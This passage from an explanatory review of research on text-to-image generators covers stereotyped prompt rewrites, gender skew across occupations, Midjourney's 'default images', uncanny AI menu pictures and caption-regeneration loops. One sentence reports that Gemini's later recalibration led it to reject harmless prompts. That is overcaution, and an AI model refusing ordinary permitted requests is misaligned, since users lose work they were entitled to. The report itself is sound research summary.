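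To test whether the added words change the pictures, Urman and colleagues used two generators without a rewriter of their own, SDXL Lightning and FLUX.2-dev. They gave each one the original prompts and GPT-Image-1.5's rewrites for the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia and India. A vision-language model described every picture, and they compared the vocabulary of the descriptions. Kangaroos and the outback became distinctive of Australia only with the rewrites, as did cobblestones and pubs for the United Kingdom. With the rewrites, the flattening score of the descriptions rose from 0.75 to 0.86 for SDXL Lightning and from 0.85 to 0.98 for FLUX.2-dev.

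India was a partial exception, because the generators and the rewriter each contributed different stereotypes. The generators drew bindis, dhotis and curry when given the original prompts, and the rewriter added marigolds and the Taj Mahal.

The rewriter's share is hard to measure. Across the three commercial systems, 33% to 46% of the distinctive words in descriptions of the pictures were already distinctive in the rewrites. But that figure includes some features that would have appeared anyway, like the bindis, and it can miss features that a rewrite caused without naming them. The controlled test is better evidence, but it used only one company's rewriter and covered only four English-speaking contexts, apart from a smaller follow-up on Switzerland in which the rewriter's effect added to the effect of language. It is unclear whether the rewriters in GPT-Image-2.5 or the latest Nano Banana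 models do the same. If they do, the companies could fix part of the problem by changing the rewriter's instructions, without retraining the image generator.

### A model trained on Shanghai

Better instructions won't help if the generator has never learned what a place looks like. One answer is to train it on local pictures. In *From Remembering to Shaping*, Yang, Nah and colleagues (2026) trained a LoRA, a small set of extra weights, for FLUX.1-dev on 312 images of Haipai architecture, a mixture of Chinese and Western styles that developed in Shanghai after the city opened to foreign trade in 1843. Eighteen people who had each spent at least three years in Shanghai then worked in pairs to build a street in virtual reality. They described buildings aloud and could ask for the LoRA whenever they were dissatisfied with the general model's output.

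The general model did not recognise local terms such as "Shikumen-style", a kind of Shanghai lane house. When a participant asked for a building that combined Chinese and Western styles, it drew exaggerated upturned brackets, lanterns and a lot of red. "It looks like a building from the underworld," the participant said. Another pair gave up on the general model and asked the add-on simply for a red restaurant. They got what they had wanted, a two-storey building in an old Shanghai style.

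These are anecdotes, and Yang and colleagues say they offered the add-on as an optional tool, not as a condition to compare. Nobody rated matched pictures from the two models. The software also added the words "Shanghai building" to the prompt whenever the add-on was on, which may account for part of any difference.

The add-on also has a default. A red restaurant in Shanghai could just as well be on the ground floor of a glass tower, and two participants disagreed about whether the old alleys or the modern city was the authentic Shanghai. But people who knew the city chose the training images for a purpose, and users could turn the add-on off. A model trained this way can correctly show a building style that a general model gets wrong, but its images are unlikely to be more varied.

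### Men and women at work

Research on gender has mostly used occupations, because labour statistics give the real shares of men and women in each job. Gupta and Brown cite a 2023 study by Bianchi and colleagues, who found that DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion drew jobs according to old stereotypes rather than the current workforce. In *Stable Bias* (2023), Luccioni and colleagues found too few women in the output of all three models they tested.

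Gupta and Brown tested whether newer models do better. They chose 20 occupations, wrote five neutral prompts for each (such as "a headshot of a judge"), and generated 20 images per prompt with each of four generations of Stable Diffusion. DeepFace, a face-analysis program, classified the 8,000 images. The table shows the approximate share of men, with US labour statistics in the first row. I split the occupations into the ten that men have historically dominated and the ten that women have.

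| | All 20 occupations | Ten historically male | Ten historically female |
|---|---|---|---|
| US workforce | 50% | 80% | 19% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 77% | 94% | 60% |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 77% | 96% | 59% |
| SDXL | 81% | 96% | 66% |
| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | 70% | 95% | 45% |

The models drew too many men in both groups. Among real social workers, 82% are women, but Stable Diffusion 2.1 drew only 22% as women. By the definition above, a male social worker is not a stereotype. The early models seem to have drawn workers as men by default, and this default often outweighed the stereotype of the particular job.

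Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, the newest of the four models, came closest to the gender split in the workforce. Nearly all of the improvement was in historically female occupations, while the share of men among its pilots rose to 98%, from between 80% and 88% in the earlier models. The paper's title better fits its other measure, the average distance from an even split, which was 28.9 points for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 29.1 for Stable Diffusion 3 Medium. This measure penalises some of the improvement, because a model that correctly draws 90% of receptionists as women moves away from an even split.

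DeepFace is a possible source of error, since its developers trained it mainly on real photographs. One of the researchers checked 50 images and agreed with DeepFace on 48. The researchers also ran every model at 512 pixels, half the width that SDXL and Stable Diffusion 3 Medium were built for, which may have affected those two models' images. Neither problem is likely to explain gaps of 20 to 30 points.

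In a small test of OpenAI's GPT-image-1, with 20 images per occupation, 70% of the firefighters and 80% of the programmers were men, compared with at least 94% for the Stable Diffusion models. All of the construction workers were men. Men make up 92% of real firefighters, so OpenAI may have done something to add women, but the sample is too small to be sure.

### Adding diversity, and adding too much

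Rewriting prompts can remove clichés as well as add them. *Can we Debias Social Stereotypes in AI-Generated Images?* (Barve, Mao et al., 2025) tested this on DALL-E 3, Midjourney 6.1 and Stability AI Core with 100 short prompts about nationalities, occupations and personal qualities. GPT-4o answered nine to twelve yes-or-no questions about the pictures, such as whether the clothing reinforced a negative stereotype. The share of "yes" answers is the paper's Social Stereotype Index. GPT-4o then rewrote the prompts to avoid stereotypes, and the researchers generated new pictures from them.

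The index fell from 0.36 to 0.14 for nationalities, from 0.35 to 0.11 for occupations and from 0.37 to 0.18 for personal qualities. The same language model wrote the new prompts and judged the results, which could make the results look better than they were. However, two of the researchers checked a sample and agreed with about 88% of the model's judgements.

But the rewriter also turned "a Bangladeshi person" into a confident, smartly dressed person in a city, and replaced the markets and villages with skylines and corporate offices. Many Bangladeshis live in villages, so a set of office pictures is also inaccurate. The index can't detect this because, unlike the score of Dehdashtian and colleagues, it doesn't use real-world proportions. Some stereotypes also remained after the rewriting. Musicians were still black men with guitars, now on a concert stage, and every dietitian still looked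 like a woman.

Barve and colleagues also interviewed 17 people, who often found the stereotyped pictures closer to what they had imagined. One expected a Bangladeshi person to have a beard but was disappointed to see no men among the "beautiful" people. If the raters who supply preference-tuning data have similar expectations, tuning could unintentionally strengthen stereotypes.

Developers can also add diversity where it makes a picture inaccurate. In February 2024, Google's Gemini produced racially diverse Wehrmacht soldiers and Vikings, as well as female popes, and Google temporarily suspended the feature. Friedrich, Welsch and colleagues report in *Beyond Overcorrection* (2025) that later attempts to recalibrate the system led it to reject harmless prompts.

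They built a test called DivBench to catch both kinds of error. It has 60 prompts. Twenty leave gender and ethnicity open, as "CEO" does, 20 imply a gender, as "pope" does, and 20 imply an ethnicity, as "Maasai person" does. The researchers generate 100 images per prompt, have a vision-language model label the people, and compute two scores:

precision = correct labels / labels that appear

recall = correct labels / labels that should appear

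Suppose a model draws only men as CEOs. The one label that appears is correct, so precision is 1, but "female" is missing, so recall is 0.5. If it draws both men and women as popes, precision is 0.5 and recall is 1. The combined score, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), is 0.67 in both cases, so leaving out women CEOs lowers the score as much as inventing women popes.

Most of the models, including DALL-E 3, Imagen 3 and FLUX.1-dev, had high precision and low recall, meaning they rarely added unwarranted diversity but often omitted diversity that was appropriate. Adobe Firefly, the exception, had the best recall and the best combined score, but it changed people's gender or ethnicity even when the prompt had determined it.

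Friedrich and colleagues then tried three remedies on Stable Diffusion 3.5. Steering pictures toward a random gender and ethnicity improved recall but led to the same mistake as Gemini's. The best method asked Llama 3, a language model, which genders and ethnicities would fit each prompt, took a majority vote over several answers, and added the result to the prompt. This raised both scores, so a developer can avoid all-male CEOs without generating female popes.

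The method works for these prompts because facts or definitions determine who can appear. It helps less with a prompt such as "a firefighter", where women can appear but make up only 8% of US firefighters. Someone still has to decide whether 8 or 50 of every 100 pictures should show a woman, which depends on whether the pictures are meant to reflect who does the job now or to widen people's idea of who can do it.

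## Strange and surreal images

Image generators tend toward conventional images but still produce bizarre ones, such as a woman wearing a live bird as a hat or a burrito full of tiny holes. Pictures can become strange through caricature, breakdown or false detail, and there is a different test for each.

A caricature exaggerates a category's distinctive features beyond any real example. Suppose the gabled roofs in a set of photographs slope at between 20 and 60 degrees. A model that draws nearly every roof at 40 degrees has lost variety, but one that draws a roof at 75 degrees has made a caricature. One can detect caricature by measuring the feature and comparing it with the most extreme real case. Guidance can cause caricature by magnifying whatever sets a subject apart, so with an open model one can also lower the guidance scale and see whether the roof becomes less steep. Stereotypes concern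 how often a feature appears, so a model that puts an ordinary sombrero on every Mexican is stereotyping, but its images would be caricatures only if the sombreros were larger than any real one, say three metres wide.

Breakdown happens when the request lies outside what the model learned. One test is to replace the doubtful word with an unrelated one and keep the same seed. If the picture barely changes, the word had little effect. Another test is to describe the thing in familiar words. If that produces a good picture, the model could draw the thing but hadn't learned its name.

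A picture with false detail is conventional as a whole but has impossible textures or parts, such as a hand with six fingers. People can easily name the subject from a thumbnail and notice the fault only when they enlarge the picture.

One picture can show more than one of these faults. A wrong picture can also look normal, such as a clock that shows 10:10 when the prompt asked for a different time.

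### Unknown words in Midjourney

In *An Exploration of Default Images in Text-to-Image Generation*, Simonen, Kiviniemi and colleagues (2026) studied breakdown in Midjourney, a commercial image generator. They use "default images" to mean similar-looking pictures that a model returns for unrelated prompts. For example, the prompt "pagpag", the Tagalog word for a dish made from food scavenged from rubbish dumps, can produce a painting of a woman with a cloud over her face. A default in the earlier sense is a single feature, such as a gabled roof, that the prompt left open.

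The researchers first tried words with several meanings and e-mail addresses, but these rarely triggered default images. Random letters, emojis and misheard lyrics often did, but few people type those in the hope of a meaningful picture. They settled on 130 more realistic prompts in six groups:

- Rare or invented names, such as "Kirk Kirkson".
- Altered words, such as "tractoajrte".
- Web addresses.
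- Finnish and Tagalog words, such as "hevonen" (horse) and "gubat" (forest).
- Glitch tokens, which are strings known to cause odd behaviour in language models, such as "rawdownload".
- Syllables and abbreviations, such as "BCD".

They searched 5.8 billion captioned images for each prompt, looking for prompts that were rare or missing. Midjourney's training data is secret, so they could not check whether it included the prompts. Some prompts, such as "www.facebook.com", are familiar but don't suggest a particular picture.

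Midjourney 6.1 generated four images for each prompt, 520 in all. Every request used the same seed, with the settings for artistic flair and surprise at zero. Two of the researchers grouped the images by eye and identified ten default images. The one they call "Lady-Birdhead" shows a woman with a bird in place of a hat. Women, birds, clouds, trees and flowers recur across the ten, sometimes merged into a single creature. The same default image appeared for several prompts, and one prompt could produce several default images.

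Simonen and colleagues suggest that Lady-Birdhead comes from the many feathered hats in portraits and fashion photographs, and that the model treats the feathers as a sign of a whole bird. This is a guess, since they had no access to the training images.

They then ran five small experiments to see what affects the default images:

- **Seed:** with a new seed, the same prompt gave a different default image that shared only some of the motifs.
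- **Style:** adding "in the style of cubism" to "kinkku" (Finnish for ham) changed the style but kept the motif.
- **Longer prompts:** when the prompt also contained familiar words, the model drew those and the default images disappeared.
- **Combinations:** two triggering prompts together still produced default images, but all 20 prompts from a group together rarely did.
- **Version:** Midjourney 6.0 and 6.1 gave very similar default images, while 5.1 and 5.2 gave more surreal or abstract ones with related motifs.

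If Midjourney uses guidance as other diffusion models do, that would explain the effect of the seed. Guidance amplifies the difference that the prompt makes to each prediction, and a word that means nothing to the network makes no difference to amplify. The picture then depends only on the starting noise, so unrelated prompts with the same seed give the same picture. If the prompts had no effect at all, all 130 would have produced the same four images. The researchers found ten default images, as well as pictures that matched none of them, so the prompts still had some effect.

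### From identical pictures to shared themes

Ordinary users rarely fix the seed, so Simonen and colleagues checked whether default images also occur in everyday use. They collected 189,432 short prompts and the resulting 757,728 images from Midjourney's chat channels, dating from July 2022 to March 2025. A program grouped images that looked alike, then discarded groups whose prompts shared too many words or had similar meanings. This left 4,715 groups containing 36,243 images, nearly 5% of the collection.

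None of the original ten default images appeared, which the researchers attribute to the random seeds. But some broader themes returned, including portraits, intricate cities and dreamlike scenes. Pictures of a town on a floating island and of a person climbing an endless staircase also recurred.

The 5% figure may include false positives. Fewer than half of the prompts were in English, but the program used a model trained mainly on English to compare their meanings. It might therefore treat "dog" and the Italian "cane" as unrelated prompts, and count two ordinary pictures of dogs as default images. The figure also covers only prompts of up to 25 characters, so it is weak evidence about Midjourney as a whole.

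Unrelated strange prompts can produce nearly the same picture if they share a seed. With different seeds, their images can still fall into a few familiar themes. Someone who invents a word hoping for something new may get one of Midjourney's most recognisable clichés. A longer prompt avoids the cliché, but often because the invented word has no effect on the image.

Users may not notice when this happens. In an online survey, 48 people saw four images, each with a prompt, and rated their satisfaction with each image from 1 to 7. For two of the images, the researchers had replaced part of the prompt with an invented word before generating the picture but showed participants the original prompt.

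| Prompt shown to participants | Prompt given to Midjourney | Average satisfaction |
|---|---|---|
| Woman in a white dress with a black raven on her head | Invented word instead of "raven" | 4.9 |
| Prompt that included leaves and flowers | Invented word instead of "leaves and flowers" | 2.6 |
| Descriptive prompt | Same prompt | 4.6 |
| Prompt unknown to the model | Same prompt | 2.4 |

The image made without the word "raven" scored slightly higher than the one made with the full prompt, because the rest of the description still produced something that could almost pass for a raven on her head. Each condition had only one image, so people may also have been responding to how attractive each picture was. Simonen and colleagues suggest that image generators could flag unrecognised words or request clarification from the user.

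### Burritos full of holes

In August and September 2026, photographs of restaurant menus and signs with strange AI-generated food pictures spread online. Unknown words can't explain most of these pictures, because "burrito" and "croissant" are common words. Creative Bloq (2026) collected examples, including noodles topped with headless, tailless shrimp that seemed to belong to an "undocumented species". *Restaurants have been serving up fake food ads for decades* (Sataua, 2026) describes cheese that melts without a clear beginning or end, and a burrito with so many tiny holes that people named it the "trypophobia burrito", after the fear of clustered holes. In pictures from a Jamaican barbecue stall, the meat looked like leather belts crawling with beetles, according to *Uncanny and unappetizing* (AInauten News, 2026), a summary of a Guardian story.

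Other pictures were too neat. Gazetteer SF's *Server farm to table* describes a rice bowl with sesame seeds spaced evenly on a perfect white sphere that might be an egg.

People who complain that the pictures are too uniform may mean that different menus look alike or that the parts of a single picture do. Uniformity within a picture can be repulsive. Bubbles in real melted cheese vary in size, and a picture that repeats the same hole hundreds of times looks more like a skin disease than food.

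By the tests above, the shrimp and the burrito are cases of false detail, since people recognised the food but objected to its parts. Mack (2026), in *Appalling AI menu pictures keep going viral*, reports a similar experience at a night market in Hollywood, where a visitor saw menu pictures that "at first seemed real". Sataua describes croissants with almost comically perfect layers. These may be caricatures, because flaky layers distinguish a croissant, but nobody has compared the number of layers with that in real croissants. Breakdown may account for a few pictures, such as those on one menu. The person who photographed it couldn't tell what the restaurant was selling.

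Lee Rainie, who directs a centre on the digital future at Elon University, told TechCrunch that optimising for "pleasingness" leads to homogenisation. Elon University's *Lee Rainie discusses why AI-generated images can all look the same* quotes him as saying that AI tends to "shave off the edges". TechCrunch also quotes Alex Lisle of Reality Defender, which sells tools for detecting AI-generated content. Lisle thinks many of the AI-generated pictures resemble a 2015 menu from the American chain Chili's because models learned from such menus, according to a Ukrainian version of the article, *ШІ генерує непривабливі і одноманітні меню ресторанів, людям це псує апетит* (Сизов, 2026). He calls this convergence and distinguishes it from model collapse.

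These explanations fit the similarity between menus but not the shrimp, which match no known species and so can't have been copied from a chain restaurant's menu. A more likely cause is that early sampling steps set the layout and later ones fill in the texture, so a model can get the shape of a burrito right and its surface wrong. Repeated editing may also contribute. Сизов reports that one user had ChatGPT edit a menu 100 times, and the food looked less and less as it should. TechCrunch tried the same thing with similar results. A restaurant that keeps updating its prices this way might get similar but milder distortions.

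The viral posts are poor evidence of how common such pictures are, because people share the worst ones. OECD's *AI-Generated Food Images on Menus Cause Consumer Backlash and Economic Harm* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, refers to economic harm, but its summary is AI-generated and gives no sales figures. Restaurants often had ordinary reasons for using the pictures. Sataua mentions a couple in San Francisco who used them temporarily while opening their first restaurant and caring for three small children. Online commenters compared the couple's focaccia to a loofah and a lung.

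### How people react to AI-generated food

Psychologists had studied the unease behind these posts before the menus went viral. In *Eerie edibles* (Diel, Lalgi and colleagues, 2025), 95 people rated 38 images of food for eeriness, warmth and realism, according to GovTech's *Why do AI-generated images of food make people uneasy*. The food looked realistic, slightly imperfect, plainly unrealistic or rotten. According to PetaPixel's *AI-Generated Food Images Can Make People Feel Uncomfortable* (2025), people found the slightly imperfect AI-generated food the most unsettling, and found both real food and highly unrealistic AI food more pleasant.

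In this pattern, called the uncanny valley, something almost realistic disturbs people more than something obviously artificial. It fits false detail well because the rest of the picture leads people to expect real food. People who dislike unfamiliar food found the imperfect images more unsettling, but sensitivity to food disgust made no significant difference. The people who called the menus disgusting may therefore have felt something closer to unease than to the disgust rotten food provokes.

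AI-generated food can also look better than real food. For *Assessing the visual appeal of real/AI-generated food images*, Califano and Spence (2024) gave ChatGPT 15 stock photographs of food and asked it to replicate them. ChatGPT described each photograph, and DALL-E 3 generated a new picture from the description. The University of Oxford's *AI-generated food images look tastier than real ones* reports that 297 people rated how appetising the pictures looked. People who didn't know how the pictures had been made found the AI versions significantly more appetising, while those who did know rated the two versions about equally.

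Some of the people who preferred the AI-generated pictures may well have suspected where they came from, even though they weren't told. In a separate experiment, people saw the pictures one at a time and correctly identified 73% of the AI-generated ones. They recognised the AI-generated sweetened yogurt 98% of the time but the apple sauce only 26%.

The researchers think symmetry, gloss and lighting made the AI pictures more appealing. DALL-E 3 also tended to add food, such as extra fries or more whipped cream. These additions exaggerate the original photograph, but the result isn't necessarily a caricature, since some real portions are just as large.

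A newer study found the opposite preference. In *AI-generated food stimuli match real counterparts in perceived healthiness and calorie content* (Diel, Pimpini and colleagues, 2026), 87 people rated 60 real food pictures and 60 matching ones from Gemini 2.5 Flash. On a scale from 0 to 100, the AI pictures scored about 11 points lower for realism and 3 points lower for willingness to eat the food. Estimates of healthiness and calories did not differ significantly.

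Across the pairs, each extra point of realism was associated with a 0.2-point increase in willingness to eat. If realism drives willingness to eat, the 11-point gap in realism would account for about 2 points of the 3-point gap in willingness. Fourteen AI pictures looked more real than their photographs, and 11 of those also made people more willing to eat the food.

The two studies differ in ways that could explain the results. The DALL-E 3 prompts left room for flattering light and generous portions, while the Gemini prompts specified food on a plain grey background and used phrases such as "not artistic". Participants in the newer study also knew in advance that some pictures were AI-generated, and they rated realism first, which may have made them more critical. Men, who made up about two-thirds of the sample, saw a larger difference in realism than women did.

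The newer study probably understates how strongly people react to a carelessly illustrated menu, because it excluded pictures with incomplete, merged or duplicated food before the experiment. People were posting pictures with faults like those in August.

### Which faults have faded

Misspelled lettering seems to have become less of a problem. Dexerto's *Uber Eats mocked over AI-generated food images and absurd new “Lelnach” dressing* (2023) described a picture of a ranch dressing with that invented name, whereas the complaints from 2026 were mostly about the food itself. Some of the clocks that Cazzaniga's models drew with the wrong time even had the requested time printed on the dial. Extra fingers, the best-known fault of models from 2022 and 2023, are also rarer, though the developers of Krea 2 (2026) still trained it to avoid them.

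Pictures of impossible food have lasted longer. 404 Media's *Ghost Kitchens Are Advertising AI-Generated Food on DoorDash and Grubhub* described "reality bending" cheesesteaks and pasta dishes in an earlier wave of them. Restaurants rarely say which model they used, and some may have used an old or free one, so the 2026 menus don't show that the best current models still make these mistakes. The damage from repeated editing is better evidence that a current product can ruin a picture of food, but a single request is much easier to handle.

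Simonen and colleagues found simple or abstract default images in early versions of Midjourney and more intricate ones in later versions. They expect default images to become rarer as models learn more words, but they didn't report how often each version produced them, and they left out version 7. Prompt rewriters may also hide the problem by replacing an unknown word with a concrete description. The remaining failures may be harder to spot. For example, the prompt "modernika" produced a default image that a user could easily take for a fantasy character of that name.

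## What happens when images are described and generated again

An image model fills in whatever its prompt leaves open. If a second model describes the resulting picture and the first draws a new one from that description, the first model has to fill in everything the description omits. In *Autonomous language-image generation loops converge to generic visual motifs*, Hintze, Proschinger Åström and Schossau (2025) repeated this exchange 100 times in a row. They found that chains with very different starting points ended in the same few kinds of pleasant, generic picture, which they call "visual elevator music".

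### From a prime minister to a red sitting room

The researchers began by collecting varied prompts. A language model, LLaMA 3.2, wrote 100 scene descriptions of at most 30 words each, using random words as inspiration. A program scored each description by how far its meaning was from its ten nearest neighbours. The program then generated a new prompt 2,000 times, each time replacing the least distinctive prompt in the set if the new one scored higher.

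SDXL drew a picture from each prompt. LLaVA, a model that can describe images, received the picture without the prompt, along with instructions to describe it "in vivid, artistic terms" in 50 words or fewer. SDXL drew the next picture from that description alone. The researchers ran all 100 prompts at seven settings of temperature, which controls how random LLaVA's word choices are. This produced 700 chains of 100 rounds each. Neither model was trained further during the chains.

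One chain began with a prompt about a prime minister studying strategy documents and trying to sell a fragile peace deal as war approaches. Milton reports in *Asked to generate diverse pictures, describe them, then reproduce them, AIs veer* that the first picture showed a man in a suit on a background of newsprint. The 34th showed a classical library, and the 100th a luxurious sitting room with red sofas and drapes. Fortune's *Visual elevator music* (2026) calls the result bland, with no people and no drama. Each step may have been small, since a man with a newspaper looks like a reader, readers sit in libraries, and an old library is a grand room.

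The researchers measured the drift with the same kind of score that Urman and colleagues used for rewritten prompts, where 0 means no change in meaning. After 100 rounds, the descriptions were on average 0.85 to 0.87 away from their starting prompts. Two different starting prompts were about 0.90 apart, so very little of the original meaning was left. Most of the change came early, and after about 20 rounds the distance between consecutive descriptions had levelled off at around 0.13 for the lowest temperatures and 0.22 for the highest.

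### Are there really 12 motifs?

The final pictures included stormy lighthouses, gothic cathedrals, cities at night, palatial rooms, villages and sports scenes. To count the motifs, the researchers used a program to divide the final descriptions into a set number of groups, with each description as close as possible to the centre of its group. Adding groups always improves the fit, so they chose the number using the "elbow" rule, which picks the point after which more groups improve the fit much less. For all 700 descriptions together, the rule gave 12 groups.

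The rule divided the 100 descriptions at a single temperature into between 14 and 20 groups, but divided all 700 into only 12. Hintze and colleagues take this drop as a sign that chains at different temperatures share their end points. Shared end points would explain why pooling the descriptions adds few new motifs, but pooling cannot remove any. If 100 descriptions contain 17 distinct motifs, then the 700 that include them contain at least 17. The figure of 12 therefore reflects how coarsely the rule divided the descriptions more than how many motifs there are.

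The groups are uneven. Three of the 12 are formal, pompous and palatial interiors, which could easily be one group, while another combines domestic scenes with food. The method would also divide a set that had no natural groups. The paper gives no count for the starting prompts, which would help show how much of the grouping the chains caused.

The experiment shows that chains lose their original subject and tend to drift toward a limited set of grand or picturesque scenes. It does not support the abstract's stronger claim that all runs converged to nearly identical pictures, because the scenes include ones as different as a lighthouse and a football match. The motifs are also not always permanent, since according to Milton, some chains that ran for 1,000 rounds suddenly switched to a different generic motif after several hundred.

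### What survives a description

Hintze and colleagues suggest that the motifs reflect the training data, perhaps an excess of stock photography and tourist pictures. But the end point also depends on what the captioning model includes in its descriptions.

Suppose a generator puts gables on 95% of houses when the description does not mention the roof, and always draws the right roof when it does. Let a be the chance that a gabled house becomes a flat-roofed one in the next round, and b the chance of the reverse. After many rounds, whatever the first picture showed, the share of flat roofs is

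a / (a + b)

A gabled house changes only if the captioner leaves out the roof and the generator draws the rarer kind. If the captioner mentions gables 10% of the time, the probability of this change, a, is 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.045. The table shows how the result varies with the captioner when the generator stays the same.

| Captioner mentions a gabled roof | Captioner mentions a flat roof | Flat roofs after many rounds |
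|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 5% |
| 10% | 90% | 32% |
| 10% | 99% | 83% |

In the first row, the chain ends up at the generator's default. In the last row, most houses have the roof that the generator rarely draws without being prompted, because the captioner almost always mentions it. Lighthouses may persist for the same reason, since a captioner is likely to mention one and a generator is likely to draw one when the caption includes the word.

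Hintze and colleagues also tried every combination of four generators and four captioners, with 40 chains each. They measured how much the descriptions changed from one round to the next. The choice of captioner explained 13.6% of the variance, the choice of generator 0.2%, and the particular pairing 0.8%. The other 85% was variation between chains that used the same two models.

This is weak evidence about the source of the motifs, because the score measures how fast the text changes rather than where the chains end. The captioner also writes the text, so one with a more erratic style would raise the score even if the pictures stayed the same. A better test would compare the final motifs of different captioners. The researchers report that every combination ended in clusters of similar images that varied slightly, but they did not measure that variation.

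Other work also points to the captioner. In *The Image Reconstruction Game*, Hakimov, D'Agostini and colleagues (2026) had one model give another a series of corrections until the second model's picture resembled a target. They tested every pairing of two describers and two generators and found that the describer mattered most. *Modal Aphasia* reports that leading models can reproduce famous film artwork almost perfectly but confuse crucial details when they describe it.

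The instruction to the captioner also affects the result. Asking for "vivid, artistic terms" encourages descriptions of dramatic skies and rich interiors whatever the picture shows, and the paper reports no test with a plainer instruction. In a text-only experiment, *Geometric Dynamics of Agentic Loops in Large Language Models* (2025) found that the same language model settled into a stable pattern when it repeatedly paraphrased a text, but not when it repeatedly negated one.

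Dogan, Weiss and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Associational Biases in Inter-Model Communication of Large Generative Models*, gave LLaVA a narrower instruction, to describe only a person's activity or emotion. Over repeated rounds, the people in the images tended to become younger, and in the chains about emotions they also tended to look more female. Such descriptions can easily leave out age and gender, and the generator then has to supply both each time, as it does with the unmentioned roof.

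The image generator's settings probably also strengthened its defaults. Hintze and colleagues ran SDXL at a guidance scale of 7.5, so every round could exaggerate whatever the description made more likely. They also ran it at half its intended width.

### From a white dot to a moon

*Mimesis and Machinic Agency* (Negueruela del Castillo, Neri and Ballesteros Zapata, 2024) describes an earlier artistic experiment that connected Stable Diffusion 1.5 to a different captioner, CLIP Interrogator, which assembles a description from a large list of terms, including art styles and online trends. Some chains started with a white dot on a black background, which the descriptions turned into a moon in a dark sky, Humpty Dumpty as an egg, or a round stone. Even plain colours soon became recognisable scenes or patterns, and the loop never turned a complex picture back into a simple one.

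Hintze and colleagues describe the motifs as "high-probability attractors", but this cannot mean that the chains move toward the images with the highest probability density. Karczewski and colleagues found that these images are blank, blurred or cartoon-like. A chain moving toward them would have stayed near the white dot or reached something even emptier, but the chains moved toward subjects that have a name.

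Other chains began with buildings. Pictures of Renaissance and Baroque Rome led to squares and colonnades, and colonnades often led to indoor scenes. Skyscrapers led to views of a city from above. Hintze's chains similarly ended with palatial rooms and cities at night.

Negueruela del Castillo and colleagues nevertheless concluded that their loop always moves on to new themes. They compared each round with the few before it, which shows when a chain changes its subject but not whether different chains keep returning to the same subjects. A chain could keep moving between palaces, cities and forests without ever reaching an unusual subject. The style terms may also have caused more of these changes than LLaVA's short paragraphs did. The paper gives example sequences and plots but no count of chains, so the two results are hard to compare directly.

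### Shorter tests on newer systems

Hintze and colleagues tested only generators from 2022 and 2023. The tests on newer systems are much shorter. *Saying the Unsaid* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o as the captioner and DALL-E 3 as the generator, and ran three chains of five rounds for each of 400 pairs of everyday things, such as a cow and a cola. For 246 of the pairs, at least one of the 15 descriptions left out one or both things. The captioner had instructions to cover every detail of the picture, so a strict word limit cannot be the only cause of such losses.

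Pairs that survived in OpenAI's system also tended to survive in systems from StepFun and Qwen, two Chinese developers, with a correlation of about 0.5 between survival rates. Similar training data would explain this, though Zhao and colleagues could not examine the data. Unusual combinations failed more often. When the prompt placed something on a television screen, 74% of cases failed, but only 43% did when the researchers added a cartoon style, presumably because cartoons often appear on television.

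Zhao and colleagues also tried a few examples with the image generator built into GPT-4o in March 2025. In one, a dog on a television eventually became a dog in a picture frame. In *The Telephone Game*, Mollah, Gupta and colleagues (2025) propose repeatedly describing and regenerating images in this way as a standard test for models that both read and draw images.

Five rounds are too few to show whether a newer system would end up producing images of lighthouses and palaces. Better models should lose less in each round, but that may only delay the result. In the house example, if the captioner and generator halved both a and b, the share of flat roofs would take about twice as long to approach the same value.

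Using the image itself as the input avoids the description step but degrades the image. *SCHEMA for Gemini 3 Pro Image* (2026) reports that when each of that model's outputs serves as the reference for the next, small defects appear after the first edit, and by the third there is smudging and a serious loss of detail. It gives no measurements. The repeatedly edited menus changed in a similar way, with the food getting stranger but not turning into a different subject, such as a cathedral.

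### Chains of people

Hintze and colleagues compare their loop to experiments in which people pass on stories and drawings. In the 1930s the psychologist Frederic Bartlett had one person reproduce a story or picture from memory, gave the result to the next person, and so on. The material became simpler and closer to what the participants already expected.

Researchers now call this kind of process iterated learning when each person learns from the previous person's output. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026) describes a 2007 experiment by Kalish and colleagues in which people learned a relationship between two quantities from examples the previous person had produced. Whatever relationship the chain started with, within one to four generations people produced a straight line in which both quantities rose together.

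Griffiths and Kalish proved in the same year why a chain can lose its starting point. Suppose each learner has prior expectations p(h) about which hypothesis h is true. After seeing data d, the learner adopts a hypothesis with probability

p(h | d) ∝ p(d | h) p(h)

and uses it to produce data for the next learner. If one learner's hypotheses already follow the prior p(h), this rule gives the next learner's hypotheses the same distribution. The prior is therefore stable, and under mild conditions every chain approaches it. In the long run the chain reveals what the learners expected, and nothing about the first set of data.

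*Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?* (2025) explains that the proof holds only if every learner has the same prior and adopts hypotheses in proportion to their probability. The loop between LLaVA and SDXL meets neither condition. The two models learned from different data, LLaVA picks the most likely word almost every time at low temperatures, and guidance keeps SDXL from generating images in proportion to their probability. So we can't infer how often lighthouses appear in the training images from how often they appear at the end of the chains.

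A human experiment that alternated between pictures and words is a closer comparison. In *Comparing Abstraction in Humans and Large Language Models Using Multimodal Serial Reproduction* (Kumar, Marjieh and colleagues, 2024), 348 people passed on patterns of red and white squares in a 7-by-7 grid. In 100 chains, each person saw a pattern for five seconds and redrew it. In another 100, one person described the pattern and the next drew it from the description. The chains with descriptions produced simpler patterns, and the most common were easily named ones such as checkerboards, squares and stripes.

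People's pictures also drift toward what is easy to describe when they have to be put into words. Adding descriptions made less difference in the same experiment with GPT-4. Kumar and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 relies on language even for purely visual tasks. But GPT-4 had to write each grid as ones and zeros, so even its picture-only chains went through text.

Hintze and colleagues extend the comparison to myths, noting that more than 500 cultures have stories about a flood. That parallel is looser, because stories travel between societies and real floods happen in many places. They also note that people who communicate through drawings and can respond to each other preserve more variety than a one-way chain does. The loop had no such feedback, so the prime minister's disappearance went uncorrected.

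### Retraining on generated images

The caption loop differs from model collapse, which happens when developers train new models on the output of earlier ones. Model collapse also cannot explain the defaults of the first Stable Diffusion models, because their training images mostly predate the wide use of text-to-image generators.

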